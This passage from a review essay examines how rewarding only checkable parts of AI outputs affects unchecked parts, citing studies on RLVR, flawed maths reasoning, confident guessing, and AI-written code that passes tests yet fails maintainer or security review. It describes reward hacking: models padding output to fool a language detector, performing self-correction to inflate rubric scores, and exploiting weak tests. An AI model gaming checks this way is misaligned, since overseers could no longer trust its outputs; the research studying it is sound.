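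### Competition, selection and learning

The economic models describe competition for a limited budget. Errors can also reach the unchecked parts without such competition, and those cases need different remedies.

Competition should mainly produce omissions and shallow work. A policy limited to 500 words uses them to verify the estimate and leaves out the sentence about store managers. If this is the cause, raising the length limit or splitting the job should help. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend that employers give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a bonus for the first kind can't draw attention from the second. A developer could similarly train one policy to produce the estimates and use another to interpret them.

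Selection works differently because it doesn't change the policy. Suppose, as before, that 30% of drafts have a wrong estimate and 20% have a wrong causal claim, and the developer delivers a random draft from those that pass the check. What happens to the claims depends on which drafts contain the wrong ones:

- If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 20% of the delivered claims are wrong, and the only change is a composition effect.
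- If careless drafts tend to get both wrong, selection improves the claims. When 40% of the drafts with a wrong estimate also have a wrong claim, only 11% of the delivered claims are wrong.
- If drafts that get the estimate right tend to neglect the claim, selection makes the claims worse. In the most extreme case, every wrong claim is in a draft with a correct estimate, and 0.20/0.70 = 29% of the delivered claims are wrong.

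Selecting on the check alone therefore can't push the error rate above 29% in this example. That is still enough to increase undetected errors, because it is above the break-even point of about 24%.

A judge that picks the highest-scoring draft can do more damage. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a particular unsound claim, and the judge scores those drafts above all others. A user who receives one random draft sees the claim 5% of the time. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of four drafts, the user sees the claim 19% of the time. With 16 drafts, the user sees it 56% of the time, because a larger set is more likely to include a draft that contains it.

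Reinforcement learning can go further. A policy that earns high scores for an unsound kind of claim makes that kind of claim more often in the next round, so a phrasing that began in 5% of drafts can become the default. This can happen even when the policy has enough space, so raising the length limit won't prevent it. It requires a judge that misses the flaw, so plain RLVR can't cause it in the interpretation, which no judge scores. The characteristic sign is that the judge's score keeps rising while an independent auditor finds no improvement.

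### Evidence from people paid for part of their work

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument is about people, and economists have tested it on them. The closest match to a partial check is a field experiment in five Chinese factories, reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015). The 126 workers packaged or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS accessories. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly examine every product.

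Each worker spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus for output above an hourly target, and another with only a letter of encouragement. The bonus was worth about 40% of base pay. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by 16% and the defect rate by 72%, so workers sacrificed quality, which nobody appeared to be checking.

Defects were rare, averaging 1.2% in the letter rounds and 1.6% in the bonus rounds. That is a rise of a third, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The 72% figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which compares each worker with himself or herself. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers had to add a tiny constant. They report that its size doesn't affect the results, but the direction of the effect is still better established than its magnitude. Output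 rose enough that the factories got more good products despite the extra defects.

The effect depended heavily on how workers were usually paid. Among those who normally earned a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Among those who already earned a piece rate, output rose by less than 4% and defects did not rise significantly. The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also finds a significant trade-off only among flat-wage workers. The researchers suspect that the piece-rate workers were already producing about as much as they could. If policies behave similarly, a check should do most of its harm when a developer first introduces it, and less when the developer later increases its weight slightly.

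The letter alone raised output by about 9% over the workers' original level, and the regression showed no rise in defects. The workers evidently had effort to spare, so they could produce more without taking effort away from quality. Their spare effort corresponds to a larger budget in Wang and Huang's model.

Other studies of paid workers find less of a trade-off, or none. Hong and colleagues describe experiments in Kenya and India in which paying teachers for performance improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones, contrary to what opponents of such pay expected in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. When an economics journal paid its referees to report on time, their recommendations to the editor were as good as before,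 but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter.

Hong and colleagues conclude that people keep up the quality of unrewarded work when someone can trace it to them. A policy in training has no reputation to protect, and a reader who notices a missing caveat affects it only if the reader's reaction enters the score. The studies in which managers could see quality may therefore make partial checks look safer than they are, and the results from secret inspections are the better guide.

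Some incentive schemes improve even the unrewarded work. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues point out in *Carrots that look like sticks* (2015) that the evidence for neglect is mixed. In laboratory and field experiments reported in a 2012 working paper, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that piece rates can produce both more work and better work than a fixed wage. Their explanation is that workers don't know how well their employer can monitor them, and they take the offer of a piece rate as a sign that the employer monitors well. They then expect someone to notice defects, so quality improves. This effect depends on what workers believe about the employer, so it gives little reason to expect the same from a policy trained on a fixed score. In language models, improvements in unrewarded work would more plausibly come from skills it shares with the rewarded work, such as careful inspection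 of the data.

A British scheme paid family doctors for meeting quality targets. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, found that every measure of care, rewarded or not, improved substantially between 2001 and 2007. But within three years of the scheme's start, unrewarded care was slightly worse than expected from its earlier trend. The researchers conclude that the rewarded improvements came at the expense of "small detrimental effects" on unrewarded care.

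In the later review by Ho and colleagues, the median unrewarded measure of a simple process, such as recording blood pressure, was 4.3 percentage points below trend after three years. The median unrewarded measure of treatment was only 0.2 points below. Doctors seem to have let routine steps, or the recording of them, slip while largely keeping up treatments.

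## Does rewarding only the final answer damage the reasoning and the caveats?

Mathematics gives the cleanest test of a reward that covers only part of an output. Plain RLVR on maths problems scores the final answer but not the reasoning. A step in a derivation is usually either valid or invalid, unlike the causal claim in the discount report, so researchers can count the errors in the unscored reasoning.

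Suppose a problem asks for the absolute value of x, and a solution derives x = −5 when x is 5. The answer is 5 either way, so the solution gets full marks. A developer who treats a final-answer check as a test of the whole solution will make systematic errors, accepting every flawed solution that ends in the right answer.

### What systematic checking errors do to training

Earlier studies mostly found that errors in the check used to reward a model slow training without changing the model's final performance. But those studies simulated the errors as random, and a policy can't learn to exploit random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) introduced both random and systematic errors into the check for an arithmetic task, then used it to train two small models. With an accurate check, the models' share of correct answers rose from about 20% to about 90%.

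Random errors in the check delayed training but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the check systematically rejected right answers. In the most extreme version, the check rejected everything written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other padded its responses with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

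Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the check accepted answers that were close to correct, the models learned to give close answers. Within about 50 training steps the check was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all answers earned the same reward and accuracy stalled. Accuracy also stalled when the check accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and it collapsed almost to zero when the word was "python".

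The two words had different effects because the models learned a whole style of response along with each word. Responses that opened with "Certainly" contained mostly correct arithmetic. Responses that mentioned Python contained some code followed by an arbitrary number, presented as the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse responses containing a pattern are, on average and by the true standard, than other responses to the same prompt. When a pattern was common, a negative conditional advantage led to collapse and a positive one led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear.

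The check's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. In one comparison, a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it ended worse.

A final-answer check on maths problems rewards any solution that ends in the right answer. These solutions are sounder than average, because nearly all sound solutions end in the right answer. By analogy with the arithmetic experiments, reasoning should improve until almost all answers are right and then stop improving, even if flaws remain. A specific shortcut could do more harm. If a model often recalls a memorized answer and writes filler around it, that pattern has a negative conditional advantage (solutions with it are less sound than average), and rewarding it could replace real derivations with filler. The analogy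 is loose, because the experiments used one simple task with planted errors and judged only the answers.

Using the accurate check in one training step out of ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it in half of the steps. The models usually kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

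Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked for flawed solutions that a final-answer check would accept. They trained a small model by rewarding only its final answers, then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways the model had reached a right answer through bad reasoning. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then examined the solutions and refined the list to six.

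| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing three cases and declaring the rule true for all | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused working, then the right value with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
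| Outcome irrelevance | An error that does not affect the answer, such as −5 for 5 above | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A teacher might take off one mark for failing to rule out x = 0, but a miracle step leaves the solution with no argument. Of the model's 403 solutions with correct answers, annotators marked 152 (38%) as flawed, counting all kinds of flaw equally.

Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps come from memory. They made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. This is a correlation, and some of those answers may have been easy to guess. But if a model can recall an answer and only the final answer is rewarded, it gets the same reward for recalling the answer as for deriving it.

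In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, an open model, and had a language model grade each step on the assumption that the earlier ones were correct. Of the 388 solutions with right answers, exactly half contained at least one wrong step. Of the 1,928 steps in these right-answer solutions, 350 (18.2%) were wrong. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces those wrong steps as strongly as the correct ones around them. Correct steps made up 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions, and this reward penalizes them.

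The strongest recent models make fewer such errors. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave models 382 competition problems and required both a right answer and a complete justification. GPT-5.6 Sol met both requirements on 93.4% of the problems, so at most 6.6% of its solutions could have combined a right answer with an incomplete argument. The grader was a language model that agreed with a stronger one on 93.5% of a sample, so some of the failures may be grading errors.

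They also found some support for the idea that the parts of a model's output compete for space. When they told models to write as briefly as possible, the median model's success rate fell by 10.9 percentage points, because models skipped critical steps or asserted them without proof.

These counts show how many flaws a final-answer check lets through, but not whether answer-only training damages reasoning. Mang and colleagues report no flaw rate for their model before training, and Xie and colleagues audited Qwen3-8B before training it further. Researchers have to compare the same model before and after training to find evidence of relocation or spillover.

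### The case for spillover

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained with RLVR on 17,000 maths problems. It concludes that rewarding correct answers improves the reasoning too.

Researchers often compare such models by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. On this measure the untrained model catches up with the trained one when K is large, which had led some researchers to conclude that RLVR teaches no new reasoning. Wen and colleagues object that an untrained model can reach simple answers by luck if it has enough attempts. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are right. If a model writes G solutions to a problem and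 D of them meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions have the right answer but only 5 also have sound reasoning. For K = 10, Pass@K is about 90% and CoT-Pass@K is about 42%.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, graded the reasoning in each solution several times. The researchers report results under three rules, which require at least one, most, or all of the grades to be favorable. They also inspected some of the disputed cases by hand. The grader was independent of the training, which did not use its verdicts as a reward.

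On two sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the trained model clearly outscored the untrained model in CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. Its lead was smaller on two easier benchmarks, which the untrained model could already solve given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems all had whole-number answers.

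In a second test, which did not depend on the grader, Wen and colleagues trained fresh copies of the untrained model to imitate solutions from different stages of RLVR. Later solutions produced better copies, even when the grader had found errors in those solutions. This shows that later solutions were more useful for learning to reach right answers, but not necessarily that their reasoning was sound.

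The explanation assumes that sound reasoning is more likely to lead to the right answer (with probability α) than flawed reasoning is (with probability β). This assumption is called the Logic Prior. Under this assumption, sound solutions earn more than the average reward, so GRPO makes them more likely.

In the audit by Xie and colleagues, 194 of the 212 solutions whose steps were all correct had the right answer, so α is about 92%. Of the 785 solutions with at least one wrong step, 194 had the right answer, so β is about 25%. The average reward over all the solutions is 0.39. Sound solutions therefore receive 0.53 more than average and flawed ones 0.14 less, so training can favor sound reasoning even though half of the rewarded solutions are flawed. Pooling easy and hard problems exaggerates the effect somewhat, because GRPO compares solutions to the same problem.

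### Where the spillover stops

The argument treats flawed reasoning as a single group. A miracle step that reliably produces a memorized answer earns a reward of 1, while sound reasoning earns 0.92 on average. Training can therefore make this flaw more common even as it makes flawed reasoning rarer overall.

Wen and colleagues expect β, the chance that a flawed solution still reaches the right answer, to fall during training, but their measurements suggest that it rises on many problems. After 400 steps, nearly all the answers to most of the training problems were right, but for the median problem, the grader accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the right-answer solutions. If about 30% of solutions are flawed and almost all of them still reach the right answer, β must be close to 1. At that point GRPO has nothing left to learn from. The share of sound reasoning had risen during training,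 which is spillover, but flaws remained. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an answer-only reward may be unable to remove them. Some of the 30% may also be mistakes by the grader.

For partially verified outputs, the larger question is whether α exceeds β at all. In mathematics it usually does, because the answer depends on the reasoning. In the discount report, the estimate doesn't depend on the causal claim. The estimate is equally likely to be right whether the claim is sound or unsound, so α equals β and checking the estimate favors neither kind of claim. Spillover through this route can reach data cleaning and the choice of method, which affect the estimate. It can reach the interpretation only indirectly, through more careful inspection of the data.

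### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

Reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer in tasks where it appears to matter. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first is causal importance. They cut the model's reasoning off at each successive token (a word or piece of a word), force an answer, and record the probability p_k that the model gives to its eventual answer after k tokens. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

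causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 90% before it writes any reasoning, and that probability stays at 90% throughout the reasoning, then every term is zero and the reasoning played no part in choosing the answer.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to use. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer once with the original question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass without including every step.

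Qwen2.5-3B was trained separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward for only the final answer. The causal importance of its reasoning fell in 19 of them, and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell in 17. Both measures rose reliably only in puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague restatement of the instructions.

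The researchers then trained models to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, these models were about as accurate as the ones that reasoned, differing by about 5 points on average. On the other puzzles, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. Under this reward, reasoning therefore seems to have deteriorated mainly where the model could do without it, as the comparison of α and β would predict.

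This result doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, because the two teams measured different properties. CoT-Pass@K measures whether the reasoning is valid, causal importance measures whether the model used it, and sufficiency measures whether it determines an answer. A model could settle on an answer immediately and then write a flawless derivation, which would pass Wen and colleagues' grader but have a causal importance of zero. A model could also rely heavily on reasoning that contains a mistake. The teams also used different tasks and models. Wen and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, while the other team tested mostly a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles.

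A fall in causal importance is therefore not a rise in the reasoning's error rate, so it isn't relocation. A fall in sufficiency matters more for undetected errors, because a reader who can't follow how the model got from the question to the answer is unlikely to notice where it went wrong.

### What happened when the reasoning was scored too

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a rubric score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six kinds of flaw. They trained a small reward model to reproduce Gemini's scores, trained a policy on these scores, and compared it with the policy trained on answers alone.

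| Measure | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: right answer in at least one of 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024: right answer with sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

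Scoring the reasoning improved accuracy as well. But Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and judged the results, so the evaluation was not independent. The error counts also exclude flawed solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that the rubric could not prevent those errors. A policy might learn to make exactly these errors in place of the ones the rubric catches.

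The human labels suggest a smaller improvement. Annotators marked 38% of right-answer solutions as flawed under the answer-only reward and 33% under the rubric reward (153 of 457), a difference that could be due to chance. With four attempts per problem in each case, the number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, while the number of flawed solutions with right answers stayed almost the same. The rubric may still have made the flaws less serious, but these labels wouldn't show it because they count a miracle step and a trivial slip equally.

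Errors that do not affect the answer became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more places for a mistake. In one example, the rubric-trained model solved a geometry problem correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake while verifying the result. More serious kinds of error became less common, and a reader who wants a valid argument would probably accept that trade-off.

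Xie and colleagues scored each step separately and added this score to the answer reward. Across six maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 67.3% accuracy with a strong answer-only method, 69.0% with one rubric score for the whole response, and 72.5% with step-by-step scores. They also audited one attempt at each of 30 AIME problems. Of the solutions with correct answers, 2 of 12 contained a wrong step with the whole-response score, and none of 14 did with step-by-step scores. The audit counts are too small to show much, and the audit did not include the answer-only method.

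Training with the whole-response rubric raised the average number of self-correction phrases per response from 0.9 to 25.4. Xie and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to display effort because the rubric rewarded it. Step-by-step scores reduced the average to 14.8. So even in mathematics, where a rubric can be very specific, a policy can raise its rubric score without improving the argument.

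Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues kept the answer reward and added causal importance or sufficiency to it:

reward = answer score + weight × (causal importance or sufficiency)

With a weight of 1, both properties improved and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. Training on either property generally improved the other. A policy could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers used a stricter version of the measure that removes paraphrases of the question.

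Training the model on examples of good reasoning before RLVR also worked, and it raised accuracy. This was tested on eight kinds of puzzle where both measures had been near zero. Training on answers alone lowered causal importance from about 0.1 to 0.05 and sufficiency from about 0.2 to below 0.1, and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. When the model first learned to imitate 512 worked explanations by a stronger model, causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at about 0.75. Accuracy reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of explanations.

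### Why guessing pays

Answer-only rewards discourage the plainest caveat, "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero.

When a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, GRPO pushes the model away from abstaining. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question, where six abstain, one guesses wrong and one guesses right. The average score is 1/8. The correct guess is above average, so training makes it more likely. The abstentions and the wrong guess are equally far below average, so training makes them less likely.

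If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would raise the expected score only when p − c(1 − p) is positive, where p is the probability of being right. This requires p to be above c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 3, only if it is more than 75% likely.

Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that this has happened in practice, and that RLVR turns abstentions into confident errors. They cite earlier work in which refusal rates collapsed after such training. They also compared models on factual questions and counted the questions for which a program could not extract an answer. Calibration error in the table below is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

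| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen 32B after imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The number of unattempted questions fell sharply in both families. The Qwen model answered more than 2,400 questions it had previously left unattempted. If it was no more accurate on these than on the shared questions, about 2,000 of the new answers were wrong.

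It is less clear whether RLVR caused the drop. In the Qwen family, almost the whole drop had already appeared in the model trained only to imitate another model's solutions, so a model can learn to always answer without being rewarded for it. DeepSeek-R1 did undergo large-scale reinforcement learning, but its training also differed from DeepSeek-V3's in other ways. The program may also have counted some questions as "unattempted" because it couldn't read the format of their answers.

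DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on the questions that both models attempted. This comparison leaves out the questions that V3 declined and R1 answered, where an abstention could have become a confident error, so it doesn't disprove the claim about confident errors. Tu and colleagues report that R1's accuracy on those questions was modest.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also keep the guess and make the model label it as one. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is

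R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast was. A right answer with full confidence earns 1. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated probability q equals p, where the reward is p² on average. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it gets a higher expected reward by raising that chance.

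Not every scoring rule for probabilities has both properties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, explains why the penalty has to be bounded. The logarithmic score, which is also common, penalizes confident errors without limit. Suppose the reward were 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier version, the honest answer earns 0.09 on average and the deliberate error earns 0, so the model does better by trying to answer correctly.

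Damani and colleagues found that their method substantially improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of problem used in training and on others. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The method also outperformed separate classifiers trained to assign confidence scores after the fact.

This reward works by moving one caveat, the model's stated confidence, into the checked part. A program can score that confidence because a reference answer determines whether the result is right. In the discount report, the reward could teach the model to say how likely its 12% is to match the analyst's figure, but not to mention that managers chose whether to join, since no reference answer depends on that. A report could give a perfectly calibrated 95% confidence in its estimate and still leave the reader believing that the discount caused the rise.

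The evidence on lost abstentions has a similar limit, because other caveats don't all affect the reward the way an abstention does. An abstention replaces the checked answer, so it forfeits the reward. A hedged answer such as "between 8% and 15%" might forfeit it too if the check expects a single number. But a sentence noting that the stores were self-selected can accompany the estimate without reducing the reward, unless space is short. An answer-only reward therefore directly discourages caveats that withhold or blur the answer, while giving no incentive to include caveats about what the answer means.

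## Does code that passes its tests fail where the tests do not look?

In an open-source project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the project) reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. Researchers can therefore ask maintainers for a second judgment of AI-written code that has already passed its tests.

### What unit tests leave out

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers often train coding agents, models that edit and run code on their own, by rewarding them when all the tests pass. The checked part is the code's behavior on the tested inputs.

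Maintainers care about much that tests do not check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the coding-agent company Cognition built with maintainers of 36 projects. Its graders also consider whether a change breaks other code, touches only what it needs to, follows the project's conventions and stays readable. One task asked for a single function to handle every warning message. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there.

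Tests can also miss security flaws. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) describes an agent that wrote a password check for the web framework Django. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check so that the response takes the usual time. The agent's version returned immediately. Its answer was correct, but an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

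Tests can also miss an agent's misunderstanding of the issue. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a bug report that mentions one place in the code when the same bug also exists elsewhere. An agent that fixes only the reported place may still pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. In 9.4% of tasks, the problem human reviewers cited most often was low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass. An automated review put the figure at 4.1%. Other tests were too strict and rejected working code.

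### Would maintainers merge it?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to review 296 patches (sets of proposed changes) written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches addressed 95 issues from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches with tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, though they may have recognized some.

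The main analysis counts a patch that failed the tests as rejected. This seems reasonable, because in a small check of 27 issues, the tests rejected a valid patch for only one.

Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had already been merged. Some rejections must therefore reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68 = 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

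On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly lie between about 55% and 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The human patches had also usually been through rounds of feedback, while each model had one attempt, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The review was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

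### Did failures move from one category to another?

The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection, so METR's results are the closest thing to a record of errors moving as models got better at passing tests.

| Change of model | Patches that passed the tests | Change in the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 to 51 | Many more acceptances, but also more complaints that the core function was wrong |
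| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 51 to 60 | Hardly more acceptances; complaints about code quality replaced many test failures |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 to 63 | Mainly better code quality |

Relocation could explain the first change, but so could METR's counting method. METR counted maintainers' complaints only for patches that had passed the tests, and 70% more patches passed. Complaints about core function would therefore have risen by 70% even if the fraction of passing patches with such faults had stayed the same. The older model may have failed the same issues in ways that the tests caught. Someone who relied on the tests alone would still have accepted more faulty patches, so the change is better evidence of a rise in undetected errors than of relocation.

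The second change could be a composition effect. METR put each patch in one category, so a badly written patch that failed its tests counted only as a test failure. If the next model's patch passes the tests but is just as badly written, METR would record a new quality complaint even though the writing is no worse.

METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study published in August 2025, supports this reading. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found none ready to merge.

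| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from failures of core function, problems were about as common in patches that failed the tests as in patches that passed. Only four patches passed, which is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that many of the quality problems were already present.

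In the third change, code quality improved while slightly more patches passed the tests, which is the opposite of errors moving to where the tests do not look. Quality may have improved as a spillover from training to pass tests, or because Anthropic rewarded it directly. METR compared finished models whose training rewards are unknown, and the models also differed in other ways. Attributing any of the three changes to a reward for passing tests would require comparing each model with a version trained without that reward.

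The evidence for a growing gap is also weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. Even if the overall difference is real, it means only that acceptance improved more slowly than test scores, and the total number of flawed patches could still have fallen.

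### Newer models and merged code

Tests have since lost much of their power to distinguish between models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. On FrontierCode 2.0, published that October, the top two scores were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A patch scores zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer considers essential, and otherwise earns points for the criteria it meets. The difference between 97% and 45.5% doesn't measure flaws in test-passing code, because FrontierCode's tasks are harder and its essential requirements include correct behavior. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the benchmark.

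Maintainers miss errors too, so acceptance is an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower, and nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests did not cover. In 17 of 28 cases, the patch's tests also passed on the old code, so passing them did not show that the patch had achieved anything. FrontierCode guards against this by requiring an agent's tests to fail on the original code.

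*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 73.5% of AI agents' proposals to restructure code. Some of these introduced new security scanner warnings, with no visible discussion of security. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) analyzed 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and similarly concluded that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality. These studies count problems that got past reviewers but don't compare agents trained with different rewards.

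### Security flaws in working code

SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests security separately from function. It contains 186 requests for features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks that the known vulnerability is absent. The agents saw neither the security tests nor any description of the vulnerability. The best-performing agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so about four fifths of its working solutions were insecure.

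They also tested two generations of Google's Gemini in three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model edit files and run commands.

| Framework | Model | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3 Pro | 50.5% | 10.8% | 39.7% |
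| Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro | 34.9% | 6.5% | 28.4% |

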